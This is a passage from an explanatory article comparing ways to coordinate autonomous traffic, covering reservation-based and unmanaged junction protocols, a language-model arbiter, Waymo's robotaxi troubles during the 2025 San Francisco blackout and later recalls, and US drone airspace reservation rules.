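| Above 0.4 | Traffic backs up | Deadlock | Slightly longer delay |

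The limit of about 0.4 vehicles per second, or 1,440 an hour, follows largely from rule 1. In heavy traffic there is nearly always a vehicle waiting at the junction, and no moving vehicle can win against it. Each vehicle therefore has to stop before it can make a Claim that lasts, so the system works like a four-way stop. It still does a little better than an ordinary four-way stop because it lets vehicles with compatible paths cross together, such as four all turning right.

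The managed prototype handled at least two and a half times as much traffic on the same number of lanes. That figure overstates the manager's advantage, since none of the vehicles in the prototype turned. Still, the traffic light also coped with heavier traffic than the unmanaged system in the second set of simulations, and the unmanaged system's designers recommend a manager for busy junctions. At a quiet junction, the manager could save at most a fraction of a second per vehicle and would cost money.

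Neither design works as it stands if people are driving too. Dresner and Stone kept the traffic lights for human drivers and let driverless vehicles cross on red whenever the tiles they needed were free. When people drove half the vehicles, they waited no longer than they would at an ordinary light. When people drove only 5 per cent, the manager could instead give a green light to one lane at a time. That cut the average delay sharply, but in lighter traffic the human drivers waited longer than at an ordinary light. For the unmanaged junction, VanMiddlesworth and colleagues propose that human drivers yield to every approaching driverless vehicle. They describe the disadvantage to human drivers in both systems as an incentive to switch to driverless vehicles.

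### Lost messages

The absence of a message has opposite effects in the two systems. At the managed junction, a vehicle may not enter until it receives a confirmation. If its request or the reply is lost, it slows down and asks again, so a lost message causes a delay but not a collision. This follows from the protocol's design, and Dresner and Stone did not test it by dropping requests and replies in their simulations.

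At the unmanaged junction, a vehicle goes ahead unless it receives a Claim that beats its own. If the other vehicle's Claims don't arrive, the road seems free. Vehicles repeat each Claim many times, which makes this unlikely but not impossible. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues dropped messages at random in half-hour simulations with 0.3 vehicles per second. The system behaved normally while fewer than 40 per cent were lost. With losses of 40 to 60 per cent, there were collisions in 5 of 1,200 simulations, or one such run per 120 hours of simulated traffic. With losses of 70 per cent, there were collisions in 7 of 200, or one such run per 14 hours or so. The losses had no measurable effect on delay, so the traffic flow would not have revealed the danger.

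Losing 40 per cent of messages is a serious fault, and the researchers consider reliable radio of this kind feasible. But random loss is a fairly mild test. A broken transmitter or a building that blocks the signal could stop all of one vehicle's messages from arriving, however often it repeats them.

Combining the two systems requires care for the same reason. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest that a vehicle arriving at an unfamiliar junction should try to contact a manager and use the unmanaged protocol if it gets no reply. A vehicle with a faulty radio could then treat a managed junction as unmanaged. The other vehicles would hold reservations and not broadcast Claims, so the vehicle would receive no message telling it to wait. Storing a map of managed junctions in each vehicle would reduce the risk.

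In 1999, Reynolds published steering rules for animation and video games that let vehicles avoid each other at a junction without signals, an arbiter or messages. Lost messages therefore can't cause failures, but the vehicles give up the advance planning that makes reservations fast. Dresner and Stone point out that a vehicle following these rules can't choose its exit and may even leave by the road it came in on. The rules are designed to avoid collisions, but they don't guarantee that none will occur.

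### Pile-ups at a managed junction

The manager saves time by letting vehicles pass very close to each other. A vehicle that reacted to every apparent collision would keep braking, so vehicles approaching the junction ignore what their sensors detect inside it and rely on their reservations. As a result, if one vehicle breaks down in the middle of the junction, the others drive into it.

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how bad this could get. They stopped one vehicle at a random place in a busy junction and counted the vehicles that crashed over the next minute. With six lanes in each direction and no safeguards, the collisions did not begin to slow until more than 70 vehicles had crashed. The longer article gives the averages for junctions used only by driverless vehicles, counting the one that broke down:

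| What the manager does | Three lanes each way | Six lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Also sends a warning, which 60% of vehicles receive | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Also sends a warning, which all vehicles receive | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from refusing new requests, which works even if no vehicle receives the warning. A vehicle without a reservation stops at the edge of the junction, as it would after a lost message. The warning helps vehicles that already hold reservations. Those that can stop before entering do so, and those already inside start using their sensors again. Dresner and Stone first planned to make every vehicle brake at once, but this stranded some vehicles that would otherwise have cleared the junction, and other vehicles could then hit them.

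These results depend on the manager learning of the crash immediately, for instance from a device like the one that triggers an airbag. When Dresner and Stone delayed this notification by five seconds, about as many vehicles crashed as when the manager reacted immediately but no vehicle received the warning.

In the simulations, a single breakdown at the junction caused a crash involving an average of 3.23 vehicles. The researchers assumed, conservatively, that accidents today involve only one vehicle each. On that basis, the junction would still be an improvement if accidents became about 70 per cent less frequent. They thought this achievable because a 2002 report for the US Federal Highway Administration attributed over 95 per cent of accidents to driver error. Their argument depends on driverless vehicles removing those errors without introducing many new ones. A software fault shared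 by a whole fleet could also disable several vehicles at once, unlike the single breakdown in the simulations.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues did not run this experiment on the unmanaged junction. Its traffic is light, so fewer vehicles could collide, but it has no manager to close it after a crash.

### When first come, first served loses to a traffic light

The Texas comparisons used junctions between equally large roads. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016) showed in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (*Transportation Research Part A*) that reservations can do worse than signals where a large road meets a small one.

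In the simplest example, a main road with three lanes crosses a side road with one. In six seconds, the junction can let through six vehicles from the main road, two from the side road, or a mixture such as three and one. Each side-road vehicle therefore uses as much capacity as three main-road vehicles. In each of the first two six-second periods, six vehicles arrive on the main road and two on the side road, and then no more come. The junction needs four periods to clear them all.

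| Period | Crossing under the signal | Crossing under reservations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 main | 3 main, 1 side |
| 2 | 6 main | 3 main, 1 side |
| 3 | 2 side | 3 main, 1 side |
| 4 | 2 side | 3 main, 1 side |

The signal gives priority to the main road, so the 12 vehicles there have no delay. Each of the four side-road vehicles waits two periods, or 12 seconds, for a total delay of 48 seconds.

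With reservations, the vehicle that has waited longest goes first, and the two roads share the junction throughout. The four vehicles that cross in the first period have no delay. The eight that cross in the second and third periods each arrived one period earlier, so they wait 6 seconds each. The four that cross in the fourth period wait 12 seconds each. The total delay is 8 × 6 + 4 × 12 = 96 seconds, twice as much as with the signal.

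The extra delay is an externality. A side-road vehicle that takes its turn saves itself some time but delays three others, and first come, first served doesn't account for that. But the signal puts the whole delay on four vehicles, while reservations spread it over 12, so people on the side road might reasonably prefer reservations even though they are slower overall.

In a second example, six vehicles travel as a group along a main road through two junctions. Two vehicles on a side road will reach the second junction at the same moment as the group. The side road is longer, so they enter it earlier and can request their reservation six seconds before the group can. The manager grants it, and the six vehicles in the group each wait six seconds, for a total of 36 seconds. Signals timed in advance to keep the group moving would have delayed only the two side-road vehicles, for a total of 12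 seconds. A manager that considers only the requests it has received can't avoid the extra delay.

Reservations can also change which routes drivers choose. In the third example, drivers can take a main road that takes 80 seconds or a smaller one that takes 60, and the two meet again at a junction. A signal there makes vehicles from the smaller road wait nearly 30 seconds on average, so everyone prefers the main road, and traffic flows freely. When reservations remove that wait, everyone prefers the smaller road. It can carry 1,200 vehicles an hour, but 1,800 arrive, so the queue before the fork grows by 600 vehicles an hour while that demand lasts. As in Pigou's example, drivers overload the faster road because each chooses selfishly. The manager at the junction can't detect the problem because traffic there is moving well. Levin and colleagues conclude that vehicles on the smaller road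 would need an artificial delay or a toll, even when no other vehicle needs to cross.

To test whether this matters outside invented examples, they simulated parts of the Austin, Texas, road network using data from the regional planning organisation. The table gives the average travel time per vehicle in minutes.

| Network and level of demand | Existing type of control | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
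| Area around two main roads, 85% | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| Area around two main roads, 100% | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| Motorway with slip roads, 50% | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Motorway with slip roads, 70% | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| City centre, 70% | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| City centre, 100% | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Reservations did worse in the first two networks and cut travel time by more than half in the third. The city centre is a grid of 546 junctions, most of which join roads of similar size, and drivers can avoid a congested junction by taking a parallel street. On the motorway, long queues formed on the slip roads, apparently because the manager gave the main carriageway too much priority, though the researchers were not certain.

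With the right policy, a central arbiter should never do worse than a traffic light, because it can imitate any light by confirming requests only for the times when that light would be green. The poor results come from using first come, first served and from judging each junction by itself.

### Selling the slots

First come, first served also ignores how much each trip matters. Vasirani and Ossowski (2012), in *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks*, replaced it with an auction. Each request includes a bid, and the manager works out which tiles the vehicle needs and when. It collects bids for one second, then spends another second searching for the set of compatible requests with the highest total value. One second isn't always long enough to find the best set, but the result was nearly always within 5 per cent of the best the search could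 find in 100 seconds.

With equal bids, this auction would give the same result as the signal in Levin and colleagues' first example. Six main-road vehicles would together outbid two from the side road in each of the first two periods, and the total delay would be 48 seconds. The auction would not help the group of vehicles in the second example, because it can only compare bids it has already received.

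Bids usually differ, though, and a high bid can hold up many vehicles. Suppose a vehicle turning left across three others bids 4 euros, and each of the three bids 1 euro. The auction lets the turning vehicle through and makes the other three wait. In the simulations of a single junction, the highest bidders had about 30 per cent less delay than the lowest. The average delay was about the same as under first come, first served in light traffic but noticeably higher in heavy traffic, when the manager also rejected up to four times as many requests.

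Bidding more than 10 euros, ten times the average, brought little further benefit, because a vehicle that bids high can still get stuck behind others in its lane. The manager also can't safely cancel a confirmed reservation when a later bidder offers more.

Winners pay what they bid, so vehicles have a reason to bid less than a slot is worth to them. A VCG auction would remove that incentive, but Vasirani and Ossowski considered it too slow to compute at a junction. They were not very concerned about low bids, which they thought would mainly reduce the manager's revenue. But if some vehicles underbid by more than others, slots may also go to vehicles that value them less.

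The most obvious objection to an auction is that it is unfair, because roads are a public good and an auction lets rich people travel faster on them than poor people. Vasirani and Ossowski raise this objection in a footnote and reply that the rich would also pay much more towards maintaining and extending the roads. That reply works only if the money is spent on the roads and people who can't afford high bids benefit. A private broker that kept the proceeds would have an incentive to keep the junction congested, because congestion raises bids.

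Low bidders have some protection. When the manager rejects the vehicle at the front of a lane, it stops accepting bids from farther back in that lane. Vasirani and Ossowski argue that this prevents any vehicle from losing forever. But the rule applies to each lane separately, so richer vehicles on other roads can keep outbidding the one that is waiting. A guarantee would need another rule, such as a maximum wait.

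Prices may be more useful across a network than at a single junction. In a further version, each junction sets a minimum price for each road leading into it. If demand on a road exceeds the target by 20 per cent, the price rises by 20 per cent, and if demand is below the target, the price falls. Drivers see the prices and choose their routes accordingly. This is close to the toll needed in Levin and colleagues' third example, since an overloaded shortcut would become expensive.

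*Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2020) reports that in simulations of Madrid's main roads, this combination of prices and auctions gave shorter average travel times than first come, first served, especially in heavy traffic. High bidders still had less delay. The comparison favoured the prices somewhat, because drivers without them had no information about congestion and chose routes as if the roads were empty. The paper also argues that the technology is almost ready, but that legal and ethical questions need answers before anyone tries it on real roads.

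### A language model as the arbiter

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) uses a language model as the arbiter. Each vehicle declares its route, its priority class, the number of people on board and the weight it gives to saving energy. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is small and fast. It receives a description of the queues and of the leading vehicle on each road, then decides whether traffic on each road should go, yield or, when two queues are both long, share the junction at reduced speed.

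A language model takes a second or more to answer, which is too slow to steer vehicles. The system therefore requests a decision from the model when vehicles are up to 400 metres away, and ordinary software turns the answer into speeds over the last 200 metres. At 50 km/h, a vehicle takes about 14 seconds to cover the first 200 metres, which gives the model time to reply. The system also stores each decision in a table and reuses it when a similar situation comes up. A separate program watches for vehicles about to occupy the same tile and slows the later one, regardless of the model's decision.

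The simulations covered one junction with a single lane on each approach. The table shows the average delay in seconds per vehicle.

| Controller | Low traffic | Medium traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic light | 25.1 | 203.7 | 360.4 |
| Reservations, first come, first served | 15.1 | 87.2 | 287.0 |
| Speed advice based on a virtual signal | 23.8 | 72.9 | 264.1 |
| Language model (LIDSA) | 10.5 | 22.2 | 261.7 |

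LIDSA had a large lead in medium traffic, but the lead almost disappeared when the junction was nearly full, because a better order of crossing can't create more road space.

Even LIDSA's lead in medium traffic is hard to interpret. The fixed light let through about as many vehicles in medium traffic as in high traffic, which suggests that the junction was already at capacity. The reservation system also did far worse than Dresner and Stone's original, which caused almost no delay at a similar volume of about half a vehicle per second. The newer version accepted requests only from vehicles within 60 metres of the junction, and its vehicles were slower and could turn. LIDSA may therefore have beaten a weak form of reservation control.

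The language model also made few of the decisions. In medium traffic, the system called the model about 19 times an hour and used its table of stored decisions for nearly 1,600 further requests. Since the model also followed a fixed order of precedence, starting with emergency vehicles, a conventional program might have done much of this work. Lakas and colleagues did not test one that used the same rules, so their results don't separate the benefit of the model's reasoning from that of the rules and speed control.

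They acknowledge that the model may be sensitive to the wording of its instructions, and that a row of junctions would need further coordination. The simulated vehicles also declared their priority honestly. On a real road, an owner would have the same reason to exaggerate priority as to set Dresner and Stone's emergency flag falsely.

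## Robotaxis on city streets when the traffic lights fail

Driverless taxis share city streets with human drivers, and no reservation manager tells them when to cross a junction. They obey the same lights, signs and police officers as human drivers, and otherwise follow conventions made for people. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also runs a remote assistance service, whose staff respond when a car sends a request about an unclear situation. On 20 December 2025, much of San Francisco lost power, and many of the cars needed help at the same time.

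### What a dark signal requires

Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, drivers who meet a dead traffic light must stop as if every road had a stop sign, then go ahead cautiously when it is safe. If two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the state's vehicle code, which Humboldt County reproduces, requires the one on the left to yield to the one on the right. If one of the roads ends at the junction, the vehicle on that road yields instead.

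When a traffic light fails as the arbiter, drivers have to rely on a convention instead. The convention works only if other drivers follow it, and the City of Irvine, in southern California, warns that some people don't notice when a junction's lights are out and don't stop. A careful driver therefore has to judge what the others are about to do.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo added this check as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the staff who reply answer specific questions, and that the car's software can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for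 a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

### How the requests queued

A fire at a substation belonging to the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. The times below come from two filings to the state's Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and one by the city's transport agency, the SFMTA (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

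| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
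| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

A car that has requested confirmation waits until somebody answers, as a vehicle at a managed junction does. Waiting is safe for that car, but it may block the traffic behind it.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the time each took, but a made-up example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 staff are available for San Francisco and each check takes a minute, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulty at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once, which can overload the staff much as a surge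 of retries can overload a computing service.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. That figure counts stops, so SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, is wrong to describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary. Waymo reported that over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

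### A failed convention or an overloaded help desk

The cars may have been stranded because the four-way-stop convention could not cope with the traffic. Alternatively, the convention may have worked well enough, and the cars stood still because remote staff could not answer in time.

Most of the evidence suggests that the overloaded help desk caused the long stops. The cars followed the same rule all afternoon, and according to Waymo they had no notable trouble until requests to the help desk surged. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of those crossings without a two-minute wait. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational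 management failure".

Waymo's remedies also address the backlog and do not change the four-way-stop rule. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

The four-way-stop convention still contributed to the jams. A four-way stop can deadlock in heavy traffic, as it did in simulations by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, and in San Francisco the police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Human drivers were stuck in the same jams. But congestion doesn't explain why a car with a chance to cross would wait for a message. The check probably exists because the convention leaves the hardest part, deciding when it is safe to go, to the driver's judgement.

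The company's timeline is also incomplete. Firefighters found a car in their way at 14:20, well before the surge. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson acknowledged that poor local connectivity had delayed some confirmations, in a statement reproduced by LightSource. Adding staff doesn't help when a car can't connect to them. Investigators would need the time, place and length of each stop to separate these causes, but Waymo gives those details to the state only in confidence.

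If cars send fewer requests, the queue is shorter, but remote workers have fewer chances to catch a car's mistakes. Remote workers also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, so the public can't tell how heavily a fleet that looks decentralised relies on central remote staff.

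That office answers one car at a time and does not decide which of several vehicles goes first, so it is not a central arbiter. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free cars in a particular order. This is hard if the company's system treats each car separately. The office could become a bottleneck, as an arbiter can, but it lacked an arbiter's overall view of the traffic.

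### Emergency crews on hold

The city's separate emergency telephone line to Waymo failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo later attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests for remote assistance, so the backlog also delayed the people trying to clear the streets.

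An ambulance dispatched at 17:14 encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 17:32 the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area around a building fire. A Waymo car still blocked a fire crew on its way there, and 21 minutes after the message a dispatcher was on hold, trying to get the car removed. Seven reports described cars blocking public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes.

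SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything. The hotline had also failed during another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper accepted responsibility for the poor communication. "Absolutely we did not perform well", he said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

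### Crowds and flat batteries on 4 July

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and had to wait for a tow. Mission Local (2026) adds that stalled robotaxis then blocked the tow trucks. Each blocked car was waiting for another to move, the problem Stanford CIS had noticed in December.

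Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo's cars had struggled with growing crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began, and had eventually brought key streets to a standstill. Uber, which competes with Waymo for passengers, also blamed it for many of the obstructions. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

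The streets were already congested, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. There is also no good evidence that the help desk had another backlog. Waymo began marking regions as blacked out after December, but this would not help a robotaxi with a drained battery or one blocked by a crowd.

### Closed lanes and police hand signals

The trouble in November 2026 arose where people had temporarily replaced the normal traffic rules. Road crews can close a lane with cones, a police officer can overrule a green light, and California's highway patrol can slow motorway traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo car that tried to pass one of these patrol cars.

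Waymo's cars had been entering closed lanes for months. The Washington Times (2026) reported six entries into construction zones around Phoenix in April and seven near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo told the federal road safety regulator that its cars had failed to recognise a construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It suspended freeway service in May and issued a recall in June, but at least eight more incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

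California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The company stopped using freeways in its other markets too, and on 19 November it filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they affect 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet. The recalls consist of a formal safety notice and a software update, so the cars stay in service.

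One recall covers closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents, but had not finished the remedy when it filed. The other covers junctions where people direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Approaching drivers can normally see a traffic light, but an officer may step behind a lorry, and the car then has to retain the last instruction. Waymo finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

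### What a city can command

San Francisco's officials can close a street, but only the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission can license or ban a robotaxi company. During the power cut, each step in dealing with a stalled car took firefighters away from the emergency. They could try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally take control and move the car if the company released it.

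The state strengthened the city's position in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists these changes, some of which take effect in stages:

- Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to driverless cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.
- Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.
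- Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.
- The DMV can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates.

The two-minute deadline applies to the company's instruction to its cars. A car boxed in by traffic still can't leave, and a car without a mobile connection may not receive the instruction.

According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called the fleet's repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

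San Francisco wants regulators to act before the next emergency. SFMTA asked them to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that companies should have to prove they can handle an earthquake. In his letter, quoted by EVwire, Lurie summed up his demand as "Prove it before you deploy it". He also backed a federal bill on coordination between robotaxi companies and local safety officials, which Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed in July.

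In its January filing, Waymo said the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules to address. It also opposed requiring a new attestation each time a company significantly changes where its cars operate. The commission had given freeways as an example of such a change.

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. At the March hearing, it said its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it is not contradicted by the city's account of the power cut, which describes blocked vehicles and no collisions. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, and its records show that Waymo cars interfered with only three.

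But crash statistics don't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. That delay harms the patient, not the company or its passenger. The number of cars that could cause such a delay also rose from about 3,000 in February 2026 to 4,488 in November.

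## Drone airspace: reservations held by several competing services

Unlike robotaxis, delivery drones can't fall back on rules made for human drivers, such as lanes and stop signs, and air traffic controllers generally don't direct them at low altitude. In the United States, drone companies that serve the same area reserve the airspace for each flight through a federated system, in which no single company or agency holds all the reservations. Each operator has a service provider, either an outside firm or the operator's own software, and the providers check their plans against each other.

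The rules come from *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548), which the technical standards organisation ASTM published in 2021. InterUSS, an open-source project, maintains software that connects the providers.

### How a provider reserves a flight

A plan under F3548 consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks share even one point at overlapping times. Reserving a flight takes six steps:

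1. The operator describes the flight to its provider, which draws blocks large enough to allow for wind, navigation errors and a late departure.
2. The provider asks a shared discovery service which other providers hold flights nearby.
3. It contacts those providers directly. They send the blocks for each flight and the plan's current version number, which changes whenever the plan does.
4. It compares the plans. If there is a conflict, it looks for another route or time.
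5. It files its own plan with the discovery service, along with the version numbers it has collected. The service accepts the filing only if those numbers are complete and current.
6. It sends the new plan to other providers that have asked for news about that area.

The provider must show current version numbers again when the drone is ready to take off.

According to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, the discovery service doesn't store flight details, which protects the privacy of operators and consumers. It searches a coarse map, so it sometimes lists a nearby flight that doesn't overlap. This means an extra message for the providers, but the search doesn't miss real overlaps.

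The discovery service checks only that a provider has the latest information and doesn't compare routes, so a provider with faulty or dishonest software could list all the right version numbers and still file a conflicting plan. The main protection is testing. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts a provider, it requires a passing report from InterUSS's automated tests, according to FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*. The provider must also sign the agreement that binds the other participants.

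The system therefore combines a small central arbiter with a convention. The discovery service determines which plan was filed first, and the providers follow the rule that a later plan must avoid an earlier one. The providers exchange a lot of information but don't bargain.

### Two drones and one corridor

Suppose a pharmacy and a restaurant use different providers, and both want to fly a drone through the same narrow corridor between 14:10 and 14:11.

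| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Both providers ask about the corridor, and the discovery service lists no flights |
| 14:00:02 | The restaurant's provider files its plan with no version numbers, and the service accepts it |
| 14:00:03 | The pharmacy's provider does the same, but the service refuses because the restaurant's plan now exists |
| 14:00:04 | The pharmacy's provider gets that plan from the restaurant's provider and finds the conflict |
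| 14:00:06 | It files a new plan for 14:12 to 14:13 with the restaurant's version number, and the service accepts it |

Without the version check, both providers would have reserved the corridor, because each looked when it was empty.

The restaurant gets the airspace because its provider filed first, even if the pharmacy's operator made its request earlier. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes a similar race, in which the operator that asks second gets its plan accepted first because its provider finishes checking sooner.

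### Who has priority

F3548 lets the regulator define priority levels. A lower-priority plan must avoid a higher-priority one. If the regulator forbids overlaps within a level, the flight planned first keeps its reservation.

The US operators began with a single priority level. An update to their shared rules adds a second, according to Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft document from the drone company DroneUp, which had to comply by 6 March 2026. An operator that wants high priority must justify it to the Shared Airspace Operations Committee. Its flights may then overlap low-priority ones, including those already under way, and the providers alert the operators concerned. For example, if the committee approved a pharmacy's request, its medicine delivery could take a corridor from a restaurant's meal delivery.

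The committee guards against exaggerated claims of urgency, which are also a risk at junctions. But its members could favour some kinds of business over others, and outsiders need data to detect this. Lamprecht notes that partners had asked for a way to track the effects of high-priority flights, but the monthly report form did not yet include one.

Providers may eventually also be able to negotiate. In Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*, the co-chair of the group that wrote the standard says negotiation between providers would help with fairness, but leaves it for a later version. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists negotiation, priority and fairness among the topics for the next edition.

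### Could a large operator hoard airspace?

If the first plan filed gets priority, a large operator could reserve more airspace than it needs and keep smaller rivals out. For example, a corridor might have 60 one-minute slots in an hour. In the morning, a large operator reserves 45 of them but needs only 15. At noon, a small operator receives 20 orders and finds only 15 slots left, so five of its deliveries have to wait even though 30 reserved slots will go unused.

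F3548 does little to prevent this. ASTM states that the current version sets no requirements for fairness, although providers must log information that could support such rules later. Blocks are meant to be no larger or longer than safety requires, but the monitoring under the standard checks whether drones stay inside their blocks, which is easy for an operator that reserves far too much space.

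Dividing a route into smaller blocks can greatly reduce the airspace a flight reserves. Suppose a drone flies 6 km in four minutes. A single block covering the whole route for the whole flight reserves 24 kilometre-minutes of airspace. If the provider divides the route into 12 blocks of 500 metres and holds each for 40 seconds, the flight reserves only 4 kilometre-minutes. The drone crosses each block in 20 seconds, so this leaves some margin. An operator might choose the single block just to save computing, but that leaves less airspace for other operators.

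Early filing can be unfair even when nobody intends to hoard. A company that supplies clinics on a timetable can file well ahead, while a restaurant has to wait for a customer to order. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) criticizes first come, first served for putting operators with short planning horizons at a disadvantage. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites earlier research in which some fleets suffered more delay than others depending on when they filed.

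Connection speed also affects who gets airspace when many operators file at once. Jessen, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated two providers whose customers had to replan 40 flights after a sudden airspace restriction. One flight handled by the first provider always failed to get airspace until Jessen slowed the second provider's connection to the discovery service. During such a rush, a provider could therefore gain airspace for its customers by moving its computers closer to the discovery service.

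The FAA says the US framework assures equitable access to shared airspace. The participants have agreed on principles for cooperation, which may discourage hoarding while the group is small and the airspace fairly empty. But equal access to the filing system does not guarantee equal access to the best slots. To find out whether hoarding occurs, investigators would need to know how much reserved airspace goes unused and how often each operator's plans fail.

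An auction would make hoarding expensive, but it would favour richer operators, as it would at a junction. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* concludes that the regulator must choose which kind of fairness to aim for. Charging for reservations that expire unused would target hoarding more directly, though it would also penalise operators whose customers cancel.

### What the flights around Dallas show

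The US system grew out of a project in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, where seven drone operators expected to share airspace. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, lists them as DroneUp, Flytrex, Manna, Amazon's Prime Air, UPS Flight Forward, Wing and Zipline. Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, says it took part in the first operational flights in shared US airspace in June 2024.

The most detailed results come from Little Elm and Wylie, near Dallas, where Wing and Flytrex both deliver. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives Flytrex's figures for January and February 2026. The companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site is only 2.2 km from the centre of Flytrex's operations. Combined daily flights more than tripled from January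 to February, and Flytrex reports no airspace conflicts.

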